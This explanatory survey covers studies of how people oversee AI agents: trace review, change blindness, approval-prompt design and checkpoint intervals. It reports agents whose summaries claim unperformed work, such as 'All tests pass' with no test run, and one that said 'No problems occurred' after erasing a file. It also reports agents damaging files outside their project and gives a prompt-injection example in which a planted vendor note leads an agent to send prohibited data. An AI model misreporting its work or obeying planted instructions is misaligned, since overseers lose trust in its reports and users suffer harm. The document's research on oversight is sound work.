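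Other studies of public code have produced conflicting results on whether review of AI-written changes is getting weaker. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same level as for code written by people. That is the opposite of the trend at the company whose output doubled. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent to write the code, compared with 21.5% for code written by people. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

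Comment counts and merge times are also inconclusive. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests attracted less discussion than people's, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more discussion for four of the five agents it studied. Both found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average. One possible reason is that developers give some agents simpler tasks, which need less review whoever does them.

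Open-source maintainers have a further problem because, unlike companies, they cannot control how many people send them contributions. Agarwal and colleagues describe concern among programmers that low-quality AI contributions will flood projects and leave maintainers with the work of reviewing them. A sender may spend two minutes asking an AI tool for a change that takes a volunteer 30 minutes to reject. Twenty such changes a week would take the senders 40 minutes in total and the volunteer ten hours.

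### Errors in long agent traces

Someone who asks an agent to find a price or compare products has to check the agent's trace as well as its answer, since a plausible answer can rest on a wrong step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots.

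In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct figure. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, but the basket contained two.

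Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and several looked at it only if the final answer seemed wrong. They didn't always check further when they noticed a problem. One saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study tested whether a summary would help. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study. They judged finished answers with one of three summaries, and could still open the full trace:

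| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who missed an error often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly. For example, "check the reviews" is a good step even if the agent read the wrong reviews. However, each summary format was used with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. The list of requirements also took longest, and the extra time may have helped as much as the format.

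For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, half of them wrong in each case. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples:

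| Effect of the new display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who caught an error did so in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two came from:

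| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The catch rate was 54% with each display. Accuracy improved only because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the original display.

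The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the original display, participants were clearly less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their stated confidence could have helped decide which approvals to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared.

These results are tentative because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the difference in time includes zero, so the new display may not save any time. The interval for the difference in participants' confidence barely excludes zero, and that comparison is based on 11 missed errors with each display, some of which probably came from the same people.

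The setting may also have hidden a benefit. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and free use of a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which works equally well with either display. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. If they relied on the display alone, a better one might help them catch more errors, or the extra confidence might lead them to check even less.

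The new display showed a green tick next to each requirement the agent said it had met. The researchers added the ticks by hand without correcting the agent's account, so its false claims got ticks too. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Ticks based on an independent check might not have the same effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

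## Changes and effects the reviewer does not see

A reviewer can also miss something important in an output short enough to read in full. The reviewer may overlook an important change that is on the screen. The screen may show a command but not its effects. Or the reviewer may rely on an agent's own summary that omits something. A display that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

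### Change blindness

People often fail to notice changes between two views, even large ones. Psychologists call this change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, measured it with 48 colour pictures of real scenes. They altered one thing in each picture, for example by moving a railing or removing an object. The original and altered versions then alternated on a screen, with a grey blank of 80 milliseconds between them, until the viewer pressed a key and described the change.

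Ten people took part in each experiment. They needed an average of 4.7 seconds to find a change to an object that other people had mentioned when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds when nobody had mentioned it. Some changes took more than 50 seconds. Without the blanks, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds.

A change normally produces a flicker of movement in one place, which draws attention there. The blanks between pictures made the whole picture flicker, so viewers had to search it piece by piece. Viewers found the change much faster when a word on the screen had named the part to look at, so the pictures were not hard to see.

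Reviewers who see two versions of something at different times don't see the change happen. Suppose a user approves an agent's ten-step plan, and an hour later the agent presents a revised plan in which step seven deletes the old backups instead of moving them. The user has to remember the old step to notice the difference. Software can compare the two plans and mark the lines that differ, which should help by directing the user's attention to the change.

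People can miss a large change in something they are looking at directly. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998), an experimenter stopped pedestrians on a university campus and asked for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them. Behind the door, the experimenter swapped places with one of the carriers, who wore different clothes and had a different voice. Only 7 of 15 pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else.

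Those seven were all students of about the experimenters' age. When the experimenters dressed as construction workers, only 4 of 12 students noticed the swap. One who missed it said she had simply seen a construction worker. The researchers suggest that people had remembered a category instead of a person, and the second man fitted the same category. The samples are small, but the same could easily happen with approval requests. A developer who thinks of a request as "running the tests again" may not notice that the tests will now run on the customer database.

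### Inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible because one's attention is on another task. It doesn't depend on comparing two versions. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous, in CT scans of the lungs. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last of five scans. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* says that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and that an eye tracker showed 12 of them had looked directly at it.

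The gorilla may have been easier to miss because it was dark and the nodules were bright. In laboratory experiments, people more often notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

The gorilla result may not apply to findings that matter, since a radiologist has no reason to report a gorilla. Hults and colleagues describe a study that used MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average. This shows how much a reader's goal matters, but inattentional blindness may not be the cause. Hults and colleagues argue that only an object people had no reason to expect can clearly test for it, and radiologists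 know that scans may contain lesions. Most of the medical studies they reviewed don't meet that standard.

Marking the changes helps less with inattentional blindness. If an agent writes a new 150-line file, a comparison marks every line as new. A reviewer checking the arithmetic may look directly at a line that copies customer records to a public folder and not notice what it does. Asking the reviewer whether any line sends data elsewhere would probably work better, because the reviewer would then look for one. A comparison also can't mark a line that should have changed and didn't.

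Hiring smarter reviewers may not help. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little relationship between people's cognitive ability and whether they noticed unexpected objects. They suggest adding reviewers with different goals.

### Commands that do not show their effects

Even a reviewer who reads every word of an approval request may not know what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. More than two thirds of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults.

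The researchers judged that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. These add up to 111, so if every case belongs to at least one group, six belong to both, and automatic approval was the only problem with user review in the other 74 of the 80. A clearer prompt would have made no difference in those 74 unless it had persuaded the user to turn the prompts back on.

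One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. This command runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py, so it looks the same whether the file installs a library or erases a folder. A reviewer who sees only the command therefore can't distinguish safe runs from harmful ones, however much attention they pay, and has a d′ of zero. To tell the difference, they would have to read the file and any other files it runs. An earlier approval doesn't guarantee that the command is still safe, because someone may have edited the file since.

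Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked for approval to run a short program that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command in that program, although the same command could change other files. In another case, a user wanted to delete a file named "~", which also stands for the user's home folder. The agent didn't mark it as a file name, so the command deleted the home folder. The mistake was visible in the command, but a reviewer could have noticed it only by knowing how the computer would interpret "~".

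Reviewing the changes afterwards may not reveal the damage. In 42% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, the agent affected files or secrets outside the project it was working on. The tools that programmers use to compare versions cover only selected files within a project, so they would not show these effects.

Several steps that each look harmless can also combine to cause harm that a reviewer cannot see in any single prompt. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that records what each command did and lets the user undo it, so that people can judge a command by its effects instead of its text.

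The collected reports can't show how often agents damage files, because they cover only damage that someone discovered and published. Among the reports that included when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately. The true share is probably lower, since damage nobody has noticed is missing. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand before using an AI agent to label the collection, and they reviewed its work, but some of the less obvious causes may still be wrong.

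Like the users, the agents often did not detect the problem. Where a report included the agent's reaction, 68% of agents continued as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

### What an agent's summary leaves out

A developer who leaves a coding agent to work usually comes back to a summary the agent wrote. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

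The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from a summary. They gave each summary to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the summary implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They then compared each list with the log. The average F1 score was 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the list matches perfectly and 0 means nothing on it is right.

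These figures don't prove that the summaries were poor, because neither measure shows whether the missing actions were important. A summary that mentioned all 59 actions would be another log, and few developers need to know which 30 files an agent opened. The F1 score also counts how many times each type of action occurred, which a good summary doesn't need to mention.

Summaries left out about as much whether or not the work needed correction. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, the summary omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. A developer therefore can't take an incomplete summary as a sign that the work needs correction.

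Some summaries also claimed things that the log did not support:

| Claim in the summary | Actions in the log |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent searched the test files but never ran a test. |
| "Created PR #117." | The agent inspected the results of automated checks but created no pull request. |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The agent merged the changes, edited three files, and committed and pushed the result. |

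Only the last claim is supported. The study doesn't establish how common unsupported claims are, because its method of checking them failed. The researchers used a language model to judge the claims that simple text matching couldn't settle. On 99 claims that were also checked by hand, the model accepted 67% and the human coder accepted 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder rejected, but rejected only 7 that the coder accepted. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from the model's verdicts. Anyone who plans to have one model check another's summary should first compare a sample of its verdicts with a human's.

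### Summaries and abandoned plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a summary describes what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced each plan (P), log (L) and summary (R) to a sequence of action types. They then found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of each pair, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with or without other steps in between. From this they calculated two measures:

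divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / length of P

repair = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / length of R

Divergence is zero if the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive if the summary resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, but reports in its summary that it read, edited and tested. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or a third, because the log contains two of the three planned steps. Repair is (3 − 2)/3, also a third, because the summary matches three steps of the plan and only two of the log.

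Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a summary, the median repair was exactly zero, so summaries did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose as the log diverged from the plan (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their summaries drift back towards those plans.

Some of this correlation follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every step that the summary could share with the plan. The summary then can't match the plan better than the log does, so repair can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, whatever the summary says. Repeating the calculation with summaries taken at random from other sessions would show how much of the correlation is real. Until someone does this, the unsupported claims are better evidence of the danger than the correlation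 is.

People may also fail to notice when an agent is no longer reliable. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants tested with compromised agents perceived a problem.

### Defects behind passing tests

A reviewer who opens the code doesn't have to rely on a summary, but still has to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a blatant defect, which made the automatic tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

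One silent defect made a timetable program merge back-to-back classes as well as overlapping ones. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Another defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for the timetable to 75% for the billing program, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. They give no comparable rate for blatant defects, because participants could not hand in their work until the tests passed.

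The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they did to check, and effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect. Nearly everyone did something beyond running the required tests. The 43 failures divide up as follows:

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
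| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from checks too general to reveal the defect. Rerunning the supplied example could not expose the billing error, however carefully the participant read the result. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero. Asking people to check more would therefore help little unless they knew which cases to try.

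In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after finishing, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

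The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. Across all participants, eyes paused less often per minute in tasks where the participant fixed the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 who had one success and one failure. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures either. An employer could not use these measurements to tell whether someone had checked the code properly, just as the radiologists' eye movements did not show whether they had seen the gorilla.

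Time was a better indicator of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But fixing a defect also takes time, so not all of the extra minutes were spent on more careful checking.

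A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the two groups had partly different tasks. Comparing the two halves of the study gives stronger evidence of improvement. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence barely changed. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were more likely to expose the defect. Practice may explain some of the gain, since participants had also completed three tasks by then.

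## What a confirmation should show and ask for

The prompt to run `python3 setup.py` failed because the screen didn't show enough for anyone to judge the action. A designer can change the content of an approval request, its wording and appearance, the default answer, and what a person must do before approving. Content comes first, because a delay or warning colour can't help a reviewer judge an effect that the screen doesn't show.

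### Showing the consequence

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a vendor's note, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, although approving it would send the auditor the raw rows, which the user prohibited.

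Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from an independent record and not from the agent's own description. Check again if any of them changes after the review.
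3. State in one place what the action would do, given the steps that came before it.
4. Link that statement to the recorded steps behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice case, the screen shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to check this against the restriction.

The researchers tested the ledger against three simpler screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which makes 960 decisions in all:

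| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger (same facts as the log, consequence stated) | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

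People were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones with the ledger than with the short description. Their d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. They were also more inclined to refuse any request, which is why they approved fewer harmless ones.

About three quarters of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more information. The evidence that the ledger's arrangement of that information helped is weaker. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, volunteers' approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because that range includes zero, stating the consequence may not have prevented any harmful approvals. It probably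 saved a few seconds, though the interval for the difference in time only just excludes zero.

The volunteers received the restriction and the log together, so the study can't show which of them helped. They were also enforcing a restriction someone else had written. A user who wrote the restriction an hour earlier would remember at least some of it, and would probably gain less from seeing it again.

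Volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, whichever screen they saw. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey a chain that passes through several files.

The largest difference from real use is that half of the study's requests were harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people make errors at the same rates as in the study. For each additional harmful action it stopped, the ledger would take about 15 more hours of reading than the short description, and people would wrongly refuse about 190 more harmless requests. The true rates would differ, because people approve more readily when harm is rare. But the ledger clearly takes too much time and causes too many wrong refusals to use for every request, so a designer would have to reserve it for actions that could do serious damage.

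The statement of consequences also has to be correct. In the researchers' tests, the software that would produce these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. The volunteers saw only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues want a further study with deliberately wrong ones, which seems essential because the redesigned agent trace with green ticks made people more confident in their mistakes.

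### When explanations help

In many experiments, people who received an explanation with an AI system's answer accepted wrong answers at least as often as people who received the answer alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the explanations in those experiments didn't make checking easier. For example, using an AI's explanation to check its answer about a passage of text takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

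The argument can be put as a simplified formula. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

If 1% of answers are wrong and each mistake takes an hour to repair, checking an answer is worth up to 36 seconds of a person's time. It therefore makes sense to do a five-second check but to skip an explanation that takes a minute to read.

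Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer in easy mazes, but they reduced it in harder ones, especially when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. However, few explanations of an agent's work would be as easy to check as a route through a maze.

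Hospital doctors sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record, though they get the patient right more than 99.9% of the time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2.56 million orders for about 72,000 patients, and doctors made significantly fewer of these errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. This check takes very little effort because the photograph adds no click or alert, and a doctor can compare it with the person in the bed at a glance.

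*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result at a children's hospital system. When the record included a photograph, the odds that someone withdrew an order and placed it again for another patient were 40% lower. This measure counts only the mistakes that someone noticed. Both studies were observational, so patients with photographs may have differed from those without in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

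### Wording, colour and required actions

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, compared many versions of one dialog. They hired people to review online games, and the last game's site displayed what looked like a Windows request to install software. The request named the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. With the ordinary dialog, 63% installed the software from Microsoft and 61% from the impostor, so people hardly distinguished between the two.

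The next table covers people who saw the false name. The last column counts those who installed the software and could not pick out the publisher's name from a list afterwards:

| Change to the dialog | Installed | Installed without knowing the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% |
| Shorter text on the buttons | 48% | 42% |
| Note that antivirus software would not recognise the program | 43% | 40% |
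| Extra pop-up asking people to look at the publisher | 55% | 46% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 39% | 32% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 31% | 15% |
| Typing the publisher's name | 32% | 8% |

Each group had about 90 people, so differences of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. The extra pop-up, which people dismissed by clicking OK, most resembled the familiar "Are you sure?" and made little difference. Waiting and typing did much more to make people read the name.

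Reading the name did not always change the decision. Of the 31 people who typed the false name and installed the software anyway, 23 correctly identified the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said their antivirus software would protect them, so the researchers tried the note about antivirus software. Typing a name can make people read it, but they also need to know why it matters.

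Waiting and typing also discourage people from approving harmless requests. In a second experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer:

| Dialog | Allowed access to every file | Allowed the cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 57% |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight and ten-second wait | 19% | 24% |
| Typing the permission | 7% | 23% |

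Lengthening the wait from five seconds to ten reduced both dangerous and harmless approvals by about a third. People seem to have given up more often without judging any better. Typing reduced dangerous approvals far more than harmless ones, but it still cut the harmless ones by more than half. The groups had only 28 to 37 people each, except those with the ordinary dialog.

### How long the benefit lasts

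These people saw the dialog once, whereas someone who works with a coding agent may see one dozens of times a day. The finding that only 14% of people noticed a change in a familiar dialog comes from the same researchers' third experiment, which also tested the altered versions. With yellow on black, 15% noticed the change, so the colour no longer helped. Between 44% and 59% noticed when they had to wait or move the mouse across the text, and 74% noticed when they had to type it.

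A follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied the number of repetitions. More repetition did not reduce the share of people who noticed the change if the dialog forced them to interact with the text that changed. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with the ordinary dialog and the one that required swiping the mouse across the text. These are the shares of people who noticed the change:

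| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, repeated | Swiping, original | Swiping, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the repeated experiment, swiping lost a third of its effect within 20 dialogs, but people still noticed the change more than twice as often as with the ordinary dialog. The median time for a swipe also fell, from 32 seconds on the first dialog to under five on the twentieth, compared with two seconds for the ordinary dialog.

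These experiments each took only minutes, so they don't show whether typing or swiping would still work after months of use. What people type probably matters. Someone who types "yes" or "delete" every time will soon do it without thinking, but the name of the database about to be deleted is different each time, so they have to read it to type it.

Researchers have studied changing a warning's appearance for longer. In their three-week field experiment, Vance and colleagues told 102 students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos, and first quizzed them to make sure they knew which four. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of these apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

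The changing warning had 16 versions with different colours, symbols and animations, and each student saw a new set of four every four days. Someone has to design these versions, and the students' catch rate still fell by 11 points in three weeks. A warning that changes at random also can't use its appearance to signal danger. A coding agent could instead reserve one distinctive design for its few serious requests, so that people don't get used to it through routine clicks. This fits the finding that habituation spreads between similar dialogs, but it works only if serious requests stay rare.

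People also pay more attention when they have something to lose. In their main study, Busse and colleagues gave some of 1,236 participants a bonus that grew by a few cents with each correct approval, but they lost it all if they approved a message from an unknown sender. This reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points.

### The default answer

In the experiments with waiting, swiping and typing, people could always cancel at once, and only the risky answer took effort. Because refusing is easier, people need less evidence of harm to refuse any request, including harmless ones. None of these experiments varied only the default, which is what happens if someone presses Enter or doesn't answer.

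The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, in which people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed places at random. This may be because they could no longer click from memory. In visual search, people miss some targets because they press the wrong key, which is another reason pressing Enter should not approve anything irreversible. Approval is a reasonable default for an action the user can undo in seconds.

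### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

A designer can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, and some had no AI:

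| | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing helped people reject wrong suggestions, but on questions where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they also rejected more correct suggestions. Judging from the published averages, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. If the AI were wrong only once in 20 questions, overall accuracy at these rates would be 65% with forcing and 69% without. This estimate is rough, since a five-point gap could be due to chance, but forcing is probably worthwhile only where the AI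 is often wrong or where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be chance. They did find the forcing versions more complex. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses an approval screen by user preference may therefore choose one with which users catch fewer errors.

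An approval request could ask the user "Which folders should this change?" before showing which folders the agent would change. A mismatch would then be hard to overlook. However, the question takes time to answer, and a user who delegated the task to avoid thinking about folders may not know the answer.

### One request rewritten

In the untested example below, a user has asked an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent has written a script to do it.

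| Part of the request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Not shown | "Free up space on the test server. Keep all backups." |
| Action | Run `python3 cleanup.py` | Delete 212 files (38 GB) from the test server |
| Consequence | Not shown | 14 of these files are backups from September. The agent cannot restore them. |
| Evidence | Not shown | Links to the list of files and to the line of the script that selects them. Not checked: whether other copies exist. |
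| Answers | Yes; Yes, and don't ask again; No | Refuse; Delete the other 198 files; Delete all 212 files |
| Effort required | Press Enter for Yes | Enter does nothing. To delete all 212 files, type "delete 14 backups". |

A reviewer can find the conflict with the user's instruction within a few seconds in the new version, but can't see it at all in the original. The option to delete the other 198 files also matters, because a reviewer who can only approve or refuse everything may approve a bad action to get the rest of the work done. The phrase the reviewer has to type describes the damage, so it would be different in another request.

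The new version takes longer to read and would be a nuisance for a command that only lists files. It also requires software that can work out what a script will delete before it runs, for instance by running it on a copy of the server first. If the software can't do that, the consequence line should list the effect as unknown, and the user can ask the agent for a list of the files before deciding.

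## How often to ask a reviewer with limited capacity

Reviewers take longer to answer a request when they have to read an explanation of its consequences and type a phrase, so they can answer fewer. How often to ask depends on how much of the reviewer's time and attention each check takes and how much damage an error does before someone finds it.

### The checkpoint rule

Engineers faced a similar problem with long computer calculations. If the computer fails, the calculation has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state. Saving too often also wastes time. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), John Young derived a simple rule for how often to save.

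The same reasoning works for a person who checks an agent at regular intervals. Suppose that each check takes c minutes, that the agent makes an error every M minutes on average, and that the person checks after every T minutes of work. Checking then costs c/T minutes per minute of work. An error falls on average halfway between two checks, so it spoils T/2 minutes of work, and errors cost T/(2M) minutes per minute of work. In total:

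time lost per minute of work = c/T + T/(2M)

Lengthening the interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

T = √(2cM)

If a check takes 1 minute and errors come every 50 minutes, the best interval is √100, or 10 minutes. The table shows the minutes lost per hour of work at this and other intervals:

| Interval between checks | Checking | Redoing spoiled work | Total lost |
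|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | 1.2 | 31.2 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Checking twice or half as often as the ideal loses only three extra minutes an hour, so a rough estimate of M is good enough. Because the ideal interval between checks grows with the square root of M, an agent four times as reliable needs checking half as often.

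The quantity c includes only the fixed part of each check, such as the time it takes the reviewer to stop other work and remember what the agent was doing. If reading time is proportional to the amount of work, the total reading time is the same however often the reviewer checks.

The rule assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). The interval must also be much shorter than M. Daly's refinement in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015) adds the restart time, R, and gives an interval of √(2c(M + R)). With a five-minute restart, the interval in the example grows only from 10 minutes to 10.5.

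For human checks, the most doubtful assumption is that every check finds the error. A computer that crashes stops working, so nobody has to notice the failure, but an agent can continue after a mistake and the reviewer may overlook it. If each check has an independent chance H of catching the error, the best interval becomes:

T = √(2cM × H / (2 − H))

When H is 50%, the interval falls to about 5.8 minutes and the time lost rises from 12 minutes an hour to about 21. Under the formula, less reliable checks should therefore be made more often. This suits an instrument whose mistakes are random, but it may not suit people. They may become less reliable because they check so often, and a reviewer who has overlooked an error once will probably overlook it again.

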